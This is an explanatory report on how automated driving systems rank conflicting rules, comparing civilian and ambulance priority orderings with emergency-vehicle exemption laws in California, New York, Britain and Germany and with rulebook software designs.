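# Priority orderings for ambulances and civilian vehicles in automated driving rules

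## What is a priority ordering, and why might an ambulance need its own?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits, such as a mapped area or a top speed. It has many rules to follow, such as avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights, reaching the destination and sparing passengers hard braking, and it cannot always follow them all. A priority ordering ranks these rules so that when two conflict, the system follows the higher-ranked one. Most published orderings are for ordinary passenger cars, and whether an ambulance should have a different one is an open question.

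A robotaxi (a driverless passenger car for hire) reaches a red light at a junction late at night, when the crossing road is empty both ways. It waits, which delays its passenger by perhaps forty seconds, and few people would want it to do anything else. Then an ambulance reaches the same light on its way to a cardiac arrest. A human driver would slow, look both ways and go through, and many legal systems exempt vehicles on such calls from the duty to wait. The light, the road and the delay are the same for both vehicles, but the delay should count for more against the red light when the vehicle is the ambulance.

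The human driver works that out at the wheel. With an ADS, somebody has to work it out before the vehicle leaves the depot, because the system needs a basis for comparing candidate paths. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. The method never treats a situation as infeasible, so the vehicle must pick the least bad outcome even when all of them are bad. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would like national regulation, based on public debate, to set the main priorities and developers to settle the rest.

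Vehicles on the road already make these choices. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving systems, describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane, almost into opposing traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. It also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Probably no one would write down that second ranking on purpose. A written ordering also helps when something goes wrong. *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo robotaxis running red lights. With a written ordering, an investigator can ask whether such a car failed to detect the light or gave stopping for it too low a priority.

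Some systems learn to drive from data and may contain no written ranking. Wayve, a British developer, advertises a "robot brain" that learns from real-world environments. Such a system still resolves every conflict one way or the other, so an outsider can test the result against an ordering. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this kind for paths already driven. A path fails if the method can compute another that the vehicle could have taken and that violates the ordering less.

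### Rules, scores and rankings

In this literature, a rule is one thing the vehicle should do or avoid, together with a violation score that measures how badly a path breaks it. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. For instance, if a car strays one metre over the lane divider, Xiao and colleagues can give that path a score of one metre on the rule "stay in lane".

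The speed limit shows why a rule's score should be more than a yes or no. Censi and colleagues take a limit of 45 km/h. A crude rule scores 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise, so speeding for one second scores the same as speeding for an hour. Their better version counts the time spent above the limit. A further version multiplies that time by the largest excess speed, and the two can favour different paths. Suppose one path spends 4 seconds above the limit and peaks at 65 km/h, while another spends 10 seconds above it and peaks at 50 km/h. The first path does better if only time counts (4 against 10), but the second does better when time is multiplied by excess speed (50 against 80). An ambulance may have good reason to speed, so the design of the score matters as well as the rank of the rule.

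When every rule has its own place in the ranking, the usual way to compare two paths is lexicographic, like ordering words in a dictionary. A rule counts only if the paths tie on every rule above it. Suppose the rules are numbered from the top and *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the score of path *x* on rule *i*, where lower scores are better. Path *x* beats path *y* if there is some rule *k* with *r*ₖ(*x*) < *r*ₖ(*y*), and *r*ᵢ(*x*) = *r*ᵢ(*y*) for every rule *i* above *k*.

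At the junction, the vehicle might have three paths to choose from, with the invented scores below. Each path should leave the vehicle a set minimum time to react to a car emerging from the side road, and the safety score is the number of seconds by which the path falls short. The law score is the number of red lights crossed, and the progress score is the number of seconds lost.

| Path | Safety | Law | Progress |
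|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stop, look, cross on red | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Cross on red without slowing | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the order is safety, law, progress, the first two paths tie on safety and the vehicle waits, because waiting is lawful. If progress ranks above law, the two paths still tie on safety, but the vehicle crosses after looking, because that takes 8 seconds rather than 40. Crossing without slowing loses under both orders because safety ranks first in each. An ambulance could therefore have a different ordering from a taxi without being allowed to rush through junctions.

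The example also shows how blunt the method is. With progress above law, the ambulance would cross on red to save one second as readily as forty, because even the smallest saving outranks a lower rule. Lower rules affect the choice only when paths tie on the higher ones. If the safety score registered every trivial difference in distance to other cars, two paths would almost never tie, and the rules below safety would almost never matter. A safety rule that starts counting only below a threshold, such as a minimum clearance, allows more ties, so whoever sets the threshold also decides how often the lower rules matter.

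A rulebook is a more general object, a set of rules whose priority ordering may leave some pairs unranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. Censi and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the lane. The car can stop behind it and stay blocked, squeeze past within the lane but too close to the obstacle, or take one of two wider paths, one longer than the other, that leave enough clearance but cross the lane boundary. Their rulebook puts "do not get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom, with lane keeping and clearance between them, unranked against each other. Every way past the obstacle is therefore better than stopping, and the shorter wide path is better than the longer one, but the rulebook leaves squeezing past and the wider paths unranked against each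 other.

They regard this freedom to leave rules unranked as a virtue, since a regulator can rank what it cares about and leave the rest to developers. But when two unranked rules conflict, a moving vehicle still has to favor one, so someone must eventually decide which. This is done through refinement, which means writing a more detailed rulebook that keeps every strict preference of the original. Leaving two rules unranked also differs from ranking them as equals. Xiao and colleagues place "no collision" first, lane keeping and the speed limit together second, and comfort last. One of the three paths in their example involves a collision, so it ranks last. The other two violate only second-rank rules or comfort and are compared by their worst second-rank scores, so the path scoring 0.35 is preferred to the one scoring 0.40.

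### Five groups and a typical civilian order

A real system has far more than four rules. Chang and colleagues collect 19 and count more than 10³⁵ possible ways to order them, most of which nobody could interpret or justify. Their remedy is to sort rules into groups and rank the groups. Five groups are enough for comparing an ambulance with a civilian car:

- Safety: avoiding collisions and keeping the margins that prevent them.
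- Law: obeying signals, speed limits, lanes and the other traffic rules.
- Progress: getting to the destination without delay.
- Comfort: sparing the people on board hard braking, sharp turns and jerks.
- Courtesy: driving that other road users can predict and that does not needlessly hinder them.

A typical civilian order is safety, law, courtesy, progress, then comfort. This simplifies the baseline that Chang and colleagues use, which has seven groups and splits safety across several of them. In that baseline, rules that bear directly on safety, such as avoiding collisions, come first, followed by compliance with the road's structure, rules that promote safer and smoother traffic, predictability, and precautions against foreseeable risks. Progress and comfort share the bottom. Even a civilian car therefore does not put every safety rule first, since some safety margins rank below keeping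 to the correct side of the road.

Chang and colleagues tested how well their priority order matches what people want, using a public dataset of 92 driving scenarios in which people had said which of two paths they preferred. The order matched people's preferences about 81% of the time. That is respectable, since the typical individual in the dataset agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time. The match rose to about 86% when the researchers kept the direct safety rules on top and let the rest of the ranking vary by scenario, though any extra freedom to fit the data would produce some of that gain. In one scenario, where several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default order favoured swerving to give them more space, but most people preferred the car to hold its course.

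So the best order for a civilian car may change with the situation, and an ambulance on a call could be another such situation. The test does not show where progress should rank, however, because the dataset could not support rules on progress or comfort, and Chang and colleagues left both out. They note, fairly, that including these rules at the bottom would do no harm, but that does not show that people want them there. Other evidence is needed to justify ranking progress low in a taxi and high in an ambulance.

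### Vehicle class, current task and leg

"Ambulance" can refer to three facts about a vehicle, and an ordering that confuses them will go wrong. The first is vehicle class, such as ambulance, fire engine or family car. The second is the current task, in particular whether the vehicle is on an urgent call. The third is the leg of the job it has reached. The response leg is the drive to the patient, and the transport leg is the drive to hospital with the patient on board.

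An ambulance returning empty to its station has no more reason to cross on red than the taxi has. It has reason for a different ordering only in emergency mode, the state in which a vehicle is on an urgent call and claims its exemptions from traffic rules, usually with lights and siren on. Chang and colleagues make the same distinction when they suggest that progress might outrank road compliance for an emergency vehicle "on duty". *Routing Autonomous Emergency Vehicles in Smart Cities Using Real Time Systems Analogy* (Humagain and Sinha, 2019) sketches a system in which any automated vehicle can switch between a normal and an emergency mode. Ordinary automated cars would take people who need a hospital but no paramedic on the way, and purpose-built automated ambulances would handle more serious cases. The paper presents a concept with nothing built, but it shows that an emergency ordering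 could apply to other vehicles too.

The people who would ride in automated ambulances also distinguish between emergency and non-emergency driving. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The staff imagined a near future in which automated ambulances are common, and rated riding in the same vehicle as crew for each kind of driving. For emergency driving, they reported less trust, less willingness to ride and more anxiety, and they expected less benefit to safety. Ten of the 34 mentioned the complexity of emergency driving in their comments, including the unpredictability of other road users and the need for human judgement. The sample is small, and only one respondent had ever used a highly automated service. Every respondent also answered the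 non-emergency question first, which may have increased the difference between the ratings.

The leg of the journey matters because it changes who is exposed to a hard turn. On the response leg, the ambulance carries a crew; on the transport leg, it also carries a sick or injured person, perhaps in the middle of treatment. Speed does not always come first when a patient is on board. The National's *Abu Dhabi's new smart ambulances use data to direct patients to hospital* (2026) describes vehicles large enough to move a patient who is connected to a machine that supports the heart or lungs from one hospital to another. A planned transfer of that kind could call for a very smooth ride and no haste. Time alone is also a poor measure of progress, because an ambulance can arrive quickly at the wrong hospital. In the same fleet, a control room picks the hospital best equipped for each patient and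 can redirect the ambulance if, say, a scanner is out of service.

### Automated emergency vehicles in late 2026

A limited search, mostly in English with some Chinese, found no ambulance, fire engine or police vehicle that drives itself in emergency mode as of November 2026. One may still exist, because the search did not cover fire engines separately, or Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf country by country. It did find police patrol cars and some vehicles easily mistaken for automated ambulances.

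In the United States, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office has a patrol car called PUG (Police Unmanned Ground vehicle), which the non-profit Policing Lab donated in October 2025. Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026) describes it as able to operate on its own for most of the day. However, WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026) reports that it was not yet active in the field in January 2026, and that a trained officer would sit behind the wheel during the pilot. In a later phase, the system would fully control steering and braking, but only on preset routes, within set speeds and inside a mapped boundary, and a deputy could take over remotely. *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) adds that PUG's duties do not include high-speed pursuits. Under these plans, PUG would be classed as an emergency vehicle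 but would never drive in emergency mode.

China went further, and earlier, when Beijing began testing 15 driverless patrol cars on public roads in January 2024, according to Xinhua's *Self-driving police patrol cars tested on Beijing roads* (2024). The cars have flashing lights and Level 4 automation, which means they drive themselves within set limits and need no human to take over. The duties tested included patrols, security at large events and "emergency rescue work". Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First! Unmanned Patrol Vehicles Commence Road Testing in BDA* (2024) identifies the maker as Neolix and the test area as a development zone of 60 square kilometres. This is the nearest case found to automated emergency driving, but flashing lights and a rescue role alone do not show that a car crosses on red or exceeds the speed limit on an urgent call. Both reports also date from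 the week the test began, so they are little evidence of what the fleet was doing in 2026.

The 18 "smart ambulances" in Abu Dhabi are called smart because their data links send patients' vital signs ahead to the control room. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that an automated shuttle in southern China takes patients from the port of Hengqin to a hospital along a fixed 7-kilometre route in about 15 minutes. The shuttle runs during daily service hours and does not respond to emergencies.

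Official attention has gone mainly to how emergency crews deal with other operators' driverless vehicles. Britain opened applications in spring 2026 for commercial services with no safety driver, and the government's guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), prepares the emergency services for these vehicles. In the United States, a University of California, Berkeley survey covers crews' experiences of responding to calls around automated cars. EMS1's *Survey asks EMS, fire and police* (2026) publicised it in November.

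## What may an emergency driver do that other drivers may not?

Many countries have long had exemptions that set out when a human ambulance driver may cross on red or exceed the speed limit. An exemption is a legal provision that lifts a traffic rule for certain vehicles under stated conditions. These laws address human drivers, and whether an ADS counts as a "driver" under them is a separate problem. Even so, they are the closest thing to an official ranking of safety, traffic rules and progress for an ambulance.

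### Exemptions in four places

California's exemption is in section 21055 of its Vehicle Code. According to Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 21055*, the wording dates from 1977 and was still current in July 2026. The accompanying duty of care, in section 21056, dates from 1959, according to Justia's *CA Veh Code § 21056* (2024). New York's exemption is section 1104 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law. New York State Senate's *Authorized emergency vehicles* gives 2014 as the last revision, and Public.law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1104* shows the same text in July 2026.

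In Great Britain, section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* deals with speed limits, and *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* deal with red lights. Germany puts its exemptions in section 35 of the national road traffic regulations, the StVO, and its rules on blue lights and sirens in section 38. Fischer (2026), in *Führen von Einsatzfahrzeugen*, a training text for fire crews, notes that since October 2024 paragraph 1 of section 35 has also covered commercial carriers working for the armed forces. Ambulances come under paragraph 5a.

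| | California | New York | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Authorized emergency vehicles | Authorized emergency vehicles | Vehicles in use for ambulance, fire or police purposes, and a few others | Rescue-service vehicles; fire, police and others under paragraph 1 |
| Trigger | Emergency call, rescue work, pursuit, or the outward drive to a fire alarm | Responding to an emergency, or transporting a sick or injured person | Keeping the rule would be likely to hinder the vehicle's purpose | For ambulances, the highest urgency, to save life or avert serious harm to health |
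| Lights and siren | Red lamp, plus siren as reasonably necessary | Red lamp, plus siren as reasonably necessary (police exempt) | Not a condition | Not a condition of the exemption |
| Rules lifted | Speed, signals, lane use, right of way, turning, parking | Speed, red lights and stop signs, direction of travel, parking | Speed, red lights, keep-left and keep-right signs, stopping near signalled crossings | All rules in the StVO, so far as the conditions hold |
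| Rules kept | Reckless and drunk driving, among others | Anything outside the listed privileges | Level-crossing lights; overtaking the lead vehicle at signalled crossings; careless and dangerous driving | Police directions, criminal law, the alcohol limit |
| Care still owed | Due regard for the safety of all persons using the highway | Due regard for the safety of all persons | Due regard for other road users at the stop line; no careless driving anywhere | Due consideration for public safety and order |

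Countries differ most in when the exemption applies. Germany exempts ambulances only on calls of the highest urgency, according to paragraph 5a as quoted in *Blaulichtbelehrung Fahrzeugeinweisung*, a briefing for volunteer lifesavers from DLRG Kaufbeuren-Ostallgäu. Fire engines and police cars need only an official task that urgently requires the exemption. Singapore also ties the exemption to danger to life. Its civil defence force, the SCDF, announced that ambulances on life-threatening calls would be exempt from the rules against running red lights and making unauthorised U-turns.

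New York's requirement is much looser than California's. City of New York's *New York State Vehicle and Traffic Law* reproduces the definition of an "emergency operation", which includes transporting a sick or injured person and doesn't specify how serious the condition must be. Read literally, it covers a patient with a broken wrist. It also covers the whole drive to hospital, whereas under California's wording an ambulance driver would have to argue that this drive is part of the emergency call or the rescue. The New York definition excludes the return from a call.

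In Britain, the exemption depends on what a vehicle is being used for, rather than its type. Since 2015, section 87 has covered any vehicle responding to an emergency at the request of an NHS ambulance service, which could include a volunteer's own car. The list of vehicles exempt from speed limits differs from the list of those given special treatment at red lights. A blood-service van may treat a red light as an ambulance would, but section 87 does not mention the blood service, so that section does not exempt the van from speed limits.

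Britain also has a test of need. An emergency driver may exceed the speed limit or pass a red light only if obeying the rule would be likely to hinder the vehicle's purpose. This exemption is narrower than an ordering that simply ranks progress above law, since a court could reasonably doubt that a one-second wait hinders anything. Neither British provision mentions an urgent call, so an empty ambulance on its way home is arguably still in use for "ambulance purposes", and whether it is exempt then depends on the same test. California has no explicit test of need, but section 21056 leaves drivers answerable for an "arbitrary exercise" of their privileges.

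Only the two American laws make warning others a condition of the exemption. In Germany the right to break a rule and the right to sound the siren are separate. Brandwacht (2018), a Bavarian fire-service magazine, explains that section 38 allows blue light and siren together only in cases of the highest urgency, for instance to save life or protect valuable property. Stadt Köln's *Hinweis zum Einsatz von Martinshorn von Krankenwagen, Feuerwehr und Polizei* adds averting danger to the public and chasing fugitives. A German fire engine could therefore be exempt from a rule on a drive where it has no right to use the siren, so an automated vehicle cannot rely on warning lights in every jurisdiction to tell whether an emergency vehicle is exempt.

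Australia and China have broader clauses. Rule 306 of the Australian Road Rules, the model text for the states, exempts an emergency driver from any road rule if the driver is taking reasonable care and it is reasonable for the rule not to apply. A moving vehicle must normally show a flashing light or sound an alarm. Article 53 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law exempts police cars, fire engines, ambulances and engineering rescue vehicles on urgent tasks from restrictions on route, direction, speed and signals, as long as they ensure safety. When they are not on an urgent task, they lose this priority and the right to use the siren.

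### Rules that stay in force

The German exemption is broad but has limits. Müller (2010), in training slides on emergency driving, lists the rules crews usually need to break: keeping right, speed, following distance, overtaking, priority, red lights and regulatory signs. *Feuerwehr im Straßenverkehr*, guidance from Bavaria's fire brigade association (LFV Bayern), lists the rules they must still follow, including police directions, the criminal code, the ban on leaving the scene of an accident and the blood alcohol limit.

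Britain grants exemptions rule by rule, so an ambulance driver must obey any rule that has no exemption. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Comply with road safety regulations* warns that crews may consider disobeying a sign that has none. The 2016 regulations contain two examples. An ambulance must stop for flashing red lights at a level crossing. It may stop on the zig-zag lines beside a signal-controlled pedestrian crossing, but it may not overtake the leading vehicle as it approaches the crossing. The rules probably have no exception because looking carefully may not be enough in either place. A driver at a level crossing may not see a train until it is too late for the train to stop, and a vehicle near a pedestrian crossing may hide someone stepping out.

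The law seldom caps how far an exempt driver may depart from a rule. Section 87, for example, sets no top speed. Employers set their own limits instead. Gwent Police (2022), a Welsh force, disclosed that drivers with standard training may exceed the speed limit by no more than 20 mph. A section of the *Road Safety Act 2006* would confine the exemption to people who have completed or are taking a course in high-speed driving, but it was still not in force in August 2026. The main legal limit on an exempt driver remains the duty of care.

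### Due regard

Due regard is an emergency driver's duty to consider other people's safety even when exempt from a traffic rule. In California, this duty is separate from the exemption. A driver who carelessly crosses on red with lamp and siren on may still be exempt from the red-light rule but breach this duty. Elsewhere, the exemption applies only if the driver takes care. New York lets an emergency driver exceed the speed limit only "so long as he does not endanger life or property", and pass a red light only after slowing as much as safety requires. A driver who doesn't meet these conditions also breaks the ordinary traffic rule.

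The British rule on red lights is the most exact. An ambulance may cross a red light if stopping would hinder its work, but not in a way, or at a time, that is likely to endanger anyone or to make another driver change speed or course to avoid an accident. Suppose an ambulance needs three seconds to clear a junction, and a car on the crossing road is four seconds away. If both hold their speed, they will miss each other. But the car's driver, seeing an ambulance across the road, will probably brake hard, and the ambulance crew should have expected that. The crossing therefore breaks the rule even though nobody gets hurt. If the driver had heard the siren early and stopped in good time, it would be much less clear that anyone changed speed "to avoid an accident".

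A duty this specific is fairly easy to turn into a violation score, since a computer can estimate whether another car will have to brake. "Due regard" alone is much harder to score. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) compares the rules for vehicle makers with those for drivers. Makers must meet precise technical standards, which convert easily into formal logic, while drivers are held to open terms such as reasonable care. These terms can cover unforeseen events and competing values, but applying them requires knowledge of the physical and social setting. Exemptions add to the difficulty because they remove precise rules and leave only the open term in their place.

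One of the chapters that California lifts for emergency drivers covers drivers' duties to pedestrians, including at crosswalks. If rules are sorted into groups, "give way at a crosswalk" might well count as traffic law, but it exists to keep people from harm. A robotaxi that obeys it protects pedestrians even if its safety rules cover little. An ambulance that may set it aside needs a safety rule that gives pedestrians the same protection. Giving a civilian car's safety rules top priority is therefore not enough to keep an ambulance as careful as the law requires, because its safety rules also need to cover what the lifted traffic rules covered.

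### Negligence and reckless disregard

After a crash, courts use two main standards to decide whether the driver took enough care. The stricter is ordinary negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances.

Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 730. Emergency Vehicle Exemption (Veh. Code, § 21055)* (2024) is a jury instruction for cases involving emergency drivers. The defendant must prove that the driver was operating an authorized emergency vehicle, was responding to an emergency, and gave the required warnings. If the defendant proves all three, the jury cannot find negligence merely because the driver broke a traffic rule covered by the exemption. It can still find negligence if the driver failed to use reasonable care, "taking into account the emergency situation".

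In *Grant v. Petronella* (1975), one of the cases behind the instruction, a California appeal court held that an emergency driver who gives no warning loses the exemption, and that the jury must then judge the driving as if there had been no emergency.

English law also holds emergency drivers to the ordinary negligence standard. Solicitors Journal's *Road traffic accident update* quotes Lord Justice Judge in *Keyse v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2001), a Court of Appeal case on police driving. He said the exemptions protect emergency drivers from prosecution for disobeying speed limits, keep-left signs and traffic lights, but do not permit negligent driving. Speed alone, however, does not prove negligence.

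New York is more lenient. Subdivision (e) of section 1104 keeps the duty to drive with due regard for the safety of all persons, and denies protection to a driver who shows "reckless disregard for the safety of others". In *Saarinen v. Kerr* (1994), a claim by a bystander hurt during a police pursuit, the state's highest court decided that recklessness is the test for damages. An injured person must show more than a mistake of judgement. The driver must have deliberately done something unreasonable, despite a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly probable, and with conscious indifference to the result.

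An ambulance driver slows at a red light, misjudges the speed of an approaching car, pulls out and hits it. A California jury could find the ambulance driver negligent for the misjudgement. In New York the injured motorist would probably lose the case, because slowing and looking suggests that the ambulance driver was not indifferent to what might happen.

*Riley v. County of Broome* (2000) extended the lenient standard, reckless disregard, beyond emergencies. The case concerned a county street sweeper, and the court applied the standard because a neighbouring section of the code uses the same words for vehicles at work on the road. No one's life depended on the sweeper, so New York's leniency is not a finding that urgent medical need justifies more danger to bystanders.

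*Kabir v. County of Monroe* (2011) then narrowed the standard. A sheriff's deputy on his way to a burglary call glanced down at a screen in his car and hit the vehicle ahead. The court applied ordinary negligence because looking away from the road is not one of the privileges in section 1104. The lenient standard applies only to harm from the kinds of rule-breaking the section lists, so it covers a driver who sees a red light and decides to cross it, but not one who fails to notice a stopped car.

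### The ordering implied by existing law

Together, these laws fit the following order for an ambulance on an urgent call. Safety comes first, then the traffic rules that no exemption lifts, then progress, then the rules that an exemption does lift. Progress therefore ranks above some traffic rules, whereas in the civilian order it ranks below all of them. A British ambulance could pass an ordinary red light on an empty road but would wait at a level crossing, however little traffic there was. The statutes contain almost nothing about comfort, so they leave its place in the order open.

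The exemptions also permit this order without requiring it. Under section 1104 in New York, an emergency driver "may" pass a red light after slowing but does not have to. An automated ambulance that kept the civilian order and waited at every red light would break none of these traffic laws, though its patients might suffer. The exemptions limit how far an ordering may depart from the civilian one, but a decision to depart from it needs other grounds, chiefly evidence that the minutes saved help patients more than the extra risk harms everyone else.

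The higher rank for progress is also temporary. Under California Highway Patrol guidance, officers must obey all the rules of the road outside an emergency response. If a dispatcher cancels a call halfway, the reason for the exemption no longer applies, and the vehicle should presumably return to the civilian order immediately. Fire engines in California are a partial exception, since their exemption also covers moves between stations that an emergency makes necessary.

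New York's case law is the main difficulty for the claim that safety keeps its place in the priority order. If an emergency driver can injure someone through an ordinary error while crossing on red, and the injured person gets no compensation, the law seems to accept some loss of safety for speed. On that view, New York's real order would be something like "avoid highly probable harm", then progress, with the remaining safety margins below that.

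The usual reply is that the reckless disregard standard limits who can collect damages but does not change the driver's duty. The statutes support this reading well. Section 1104 states the duty of due regard in full before it mentions recklessness. Public.law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1144*, which requires other drivers to yield, also holds the emergency driver to "reasonable care for all persons using the highway". California's Vehicle Code separates liability from duty. Section 17004 shields individual officers from civil damages, but the public body that employs them must still pay for their ordinary negligence. In *Torres v. City of Los Angeles* (1962), the Supreme Court of California similarly held that the exemption removes liability for breaking the listed rules but leaves the common-law duty of care intact.

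But the reply does not fit *Saarinen* perfectly. The New York court read the general phrase "due regard" in light of the more specific one about recklessness, not as a separate duty that an injured person could enforce. A bystander hurt by a crossing that was careless but not reckless therefore has no claim for damages. This makes the duty weaker, even if police services and employers can still discipline the driver.

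The court's reasons are a better guide to what an ordering should contain. It wanted to keep courts from second-guessing split-second decisions that crews made under pressure, and it feared that the threat of being sued would make crews hesitate when lives were at stake. Neither reason applies to an automated ambulance, because engineers set its priorities months before any call, with time to test the consequences, and its software will not hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. A developer who deliberately made an ambulance as careless as New York's liability rule allows might even lose the rule's protection, since planning to accept obvious dangers looks a lot like conscious indifference to them. The New York cases are therefore a poor reason to give an automated ambulance weaker safety rules.

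Even taken at face value, the reckless disregard standard would change the point at which the safety rule starts to count, while still ranking safety as a whole above progress. In the red-light example, the safety score counts only shortfalls below a minimum margin. Under due regard, that minimum might be three seconds. A designer who copied the recklessness test might cut it to half a second. Paths with margins of one, two and three seconds would then all score zero, and the ambulance would take whichever made the most progress. Because the ambulance would behave very differently under the same ranking, anyone checking an ordering against the law has to look at the thresholds as well as the ranks.

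A strict ranking has a subtler problem, even under ordinary negligence. A California jury judges reasonable care in light of the emergency. Müller says the German driver must constantly weigh the mission against the risks of the driving, and should drive proportionately as a result. On either account, a margin that is reasonable on the way to a cardiac arrest may be too small on the way to a broken hip. Brandwacht's slogan for the German duty, which translates as "safety before speed", sounds like a fixed ranking, but the magazine derives it from the legal ban on excessive measures, which is itself a test of proportion. A lexicographic order cannot trade a little safety for a lot of time. It can approximate that trade only if its safety threshold varies with the urgency of the call, and somebody would have to decide by how much.

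## How can an ambulance's ordering be written into a driving system?

The law lets an ambulance on an urgent call put progress above some traffic rules, but it does not specify how to implement this in software. An engineer can keep the civilian order and switch off particular rules during a call, or keep every rule in force and move progress higher in the order. An engineer can also build the civilian and ambulance orders from a shared rulebook that contains only what they have in common. The research behind these designs consists of small simulations, planning software and people's judgements of simulated driving, and none of it tested an automated ambulance on a road.

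An invented example shows how the designs differ. An ambulance on a call reaches a red light and has three possible paths. The safety score is again how many seconds a path falls short of a minimum margin. The law score is now how many seconds the ambulance spends in the junction while the light is red, rather than how many red lights it crosses.

| Path | Safety shortfall (s) | Time on red (s) | Delay (s) |
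|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stop, then cross | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Cross at speed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The civilian order puts safety first, then law, then progress, so the ambulance waits, and crossing at speed ranks last. Legal exemptions exist largely so that an ambulance can take the option between those two. Every design below can produce that choice, but the designs differ in what else they allow.

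### Switching a rule off

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) built a small simulation that works by exemption. They wrote the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions (rules 170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog. They wanted a single text that people can read and vehicles can query, so that human and automated drivers follow the same rules. The simulation has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs.

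Before entering a junction, a vehicle checks whether the rules permit it. At a red light, they don't permit a car to enter, but they permit an ambulance to do so if crossing would not directly cause an accident, which the ambulance checks by looking for other vehicles close by. A monitor, which stands in for a roadside camera, watches a stretch of road and records a "potential violation" whenever any vehicle, including an ambulance, has not stopped at a red light. The monitor does no legal reasoning, so a validator checks whether the rules permitted what the vehicle did. If they did, as with an ambulance that met the safety condition, the violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty. Otherwise, as with the car, it is "punishable".

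Keeping that record is a strength because an ambulance service could count and review its red-light crossings, even though each was lawful. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a similar design by Manas and Paschke, which gives each rule layers of exceptions. The basic rule might forbid crossing a solid line, with an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. The system can then log that a manoeuvre broke the basic rule but met the conditions of the exception.

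The simulation by Sartor and colleagues demonstrates the logic but does not measure delays or crashes, and it assumes that the vehicles' sensors are always right. As described, the exemption depends on the type of vehicle, so an ambulance driving home empty would have it too. It also requires only that crossing not directly cause an accident. The British rule on red lights is stricter, because an ambulance breaks it even by making another driver brake to avoid an accident. An engineer could fix both faults by adding conditions to the exemption. Exemptions work well for copying a statute closely, one rule at a time, so the same ambulance could pass an ordinary red light and still have to stop at a level crossing.

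In the example, switching off the red-light rule leaves only safety and delay to compare. Stopping and then crossing ranks first, with no safety shortfall and a 10-second delay, and waiting ranks second. So far this is the intended result.

Switching a rule off for the ambulance also removes any preference for breaking it less. Suppose there is another safe way to cross, in which the ambulance edges over the line early and spends 9 seconds in the junction on red instead of 4, with the same delay of 10 seconds. With the rule off, the two crossings have identical scores and the choice between them is arbitrary. Similarly, with a speed limit off, driving 10 km/h over it is no better than driving 60 km/h over, unless a safety or comfort rule separates them.

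### Moving progress up the order

The alternative is to keep the red-light rule active but rank it below progress. Chang and colleagues suggest this for an emergency vehicle on duty, and give the example of an ambulance temporarily driving against the flow of traffic. Their benchmark has 19 rules, which the table below sorts by subject.

| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Hit no pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users; hit no vehicles |
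| Position | Stay in the drivable area, on the correct side of the road, in lane, and near the centre of the lane |
| Time to react | Keep a minimum time to collision with vulnerable road users, and with vehicles; slow down when approaching a vulnerable road user |
| Clearance | Keep a minimum distance from vulnerable road users on the road, from those off the road, and from vehicles ahead, to the left and to the right |
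| Speed | Stay below the limit |
| Progress | Reach the destination |
| Comfort | Limit jerk, braking and acceleration, and sideways acceleration |

None of the benchmark's 19 rules covers red lights, so an engineer would have to add one that does before the benchmark could represent the ambulance example. The framework allows this because each rule is a short Python function that takes a simulated drive and returns a violation score.

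The progress rule would also have to change to make an ambulance hurry. Its score depends on how close the vehicle gets to its destination before the simulated period ends, so a path that arrives half a minute early and one that arrives at the last moment both score zero. Moving this rule up the order would make an ambulance meet that deadline, but it would not favor arriving any earlier unless the score measured delay.

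If the engineer moves progress from the bottom of the baseline order to just above road compliance, it also moves above the three groups in between. One of those, the safety-enhancing group, covers keeping clear of pedestrians, so the ambulance would pass closer to pedestrians to save time, even where no traffic rule was slowing it down. The engineer could instead move road compliance down to just below progress, which leaves the safety margins above both. Chang and colleagues' suggestion fits either version, but only the second is close to what the law on emergency driving requires.

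The researchers describe the ambulance case but did not test it. They ran their driving agents through 200 common scenarios and 27 based on reports of real collisions, and none of these tests used an emergency ordering.

The comparison with human judgement, which left progress out, used data from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). Together, 65 people with driving experience in North America judged 1,682 pairs of simulated videos, picking the more reasonable driving in each pair. The scenarios contained no traffic lights or stop signs, and Helou and colleagues note that viewers find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. The 80.9% agreement that Chang and colleagues report for their baseline order is therefore evidence about clearance, lanes and collisions, but not about when a vehicle should cross on red.

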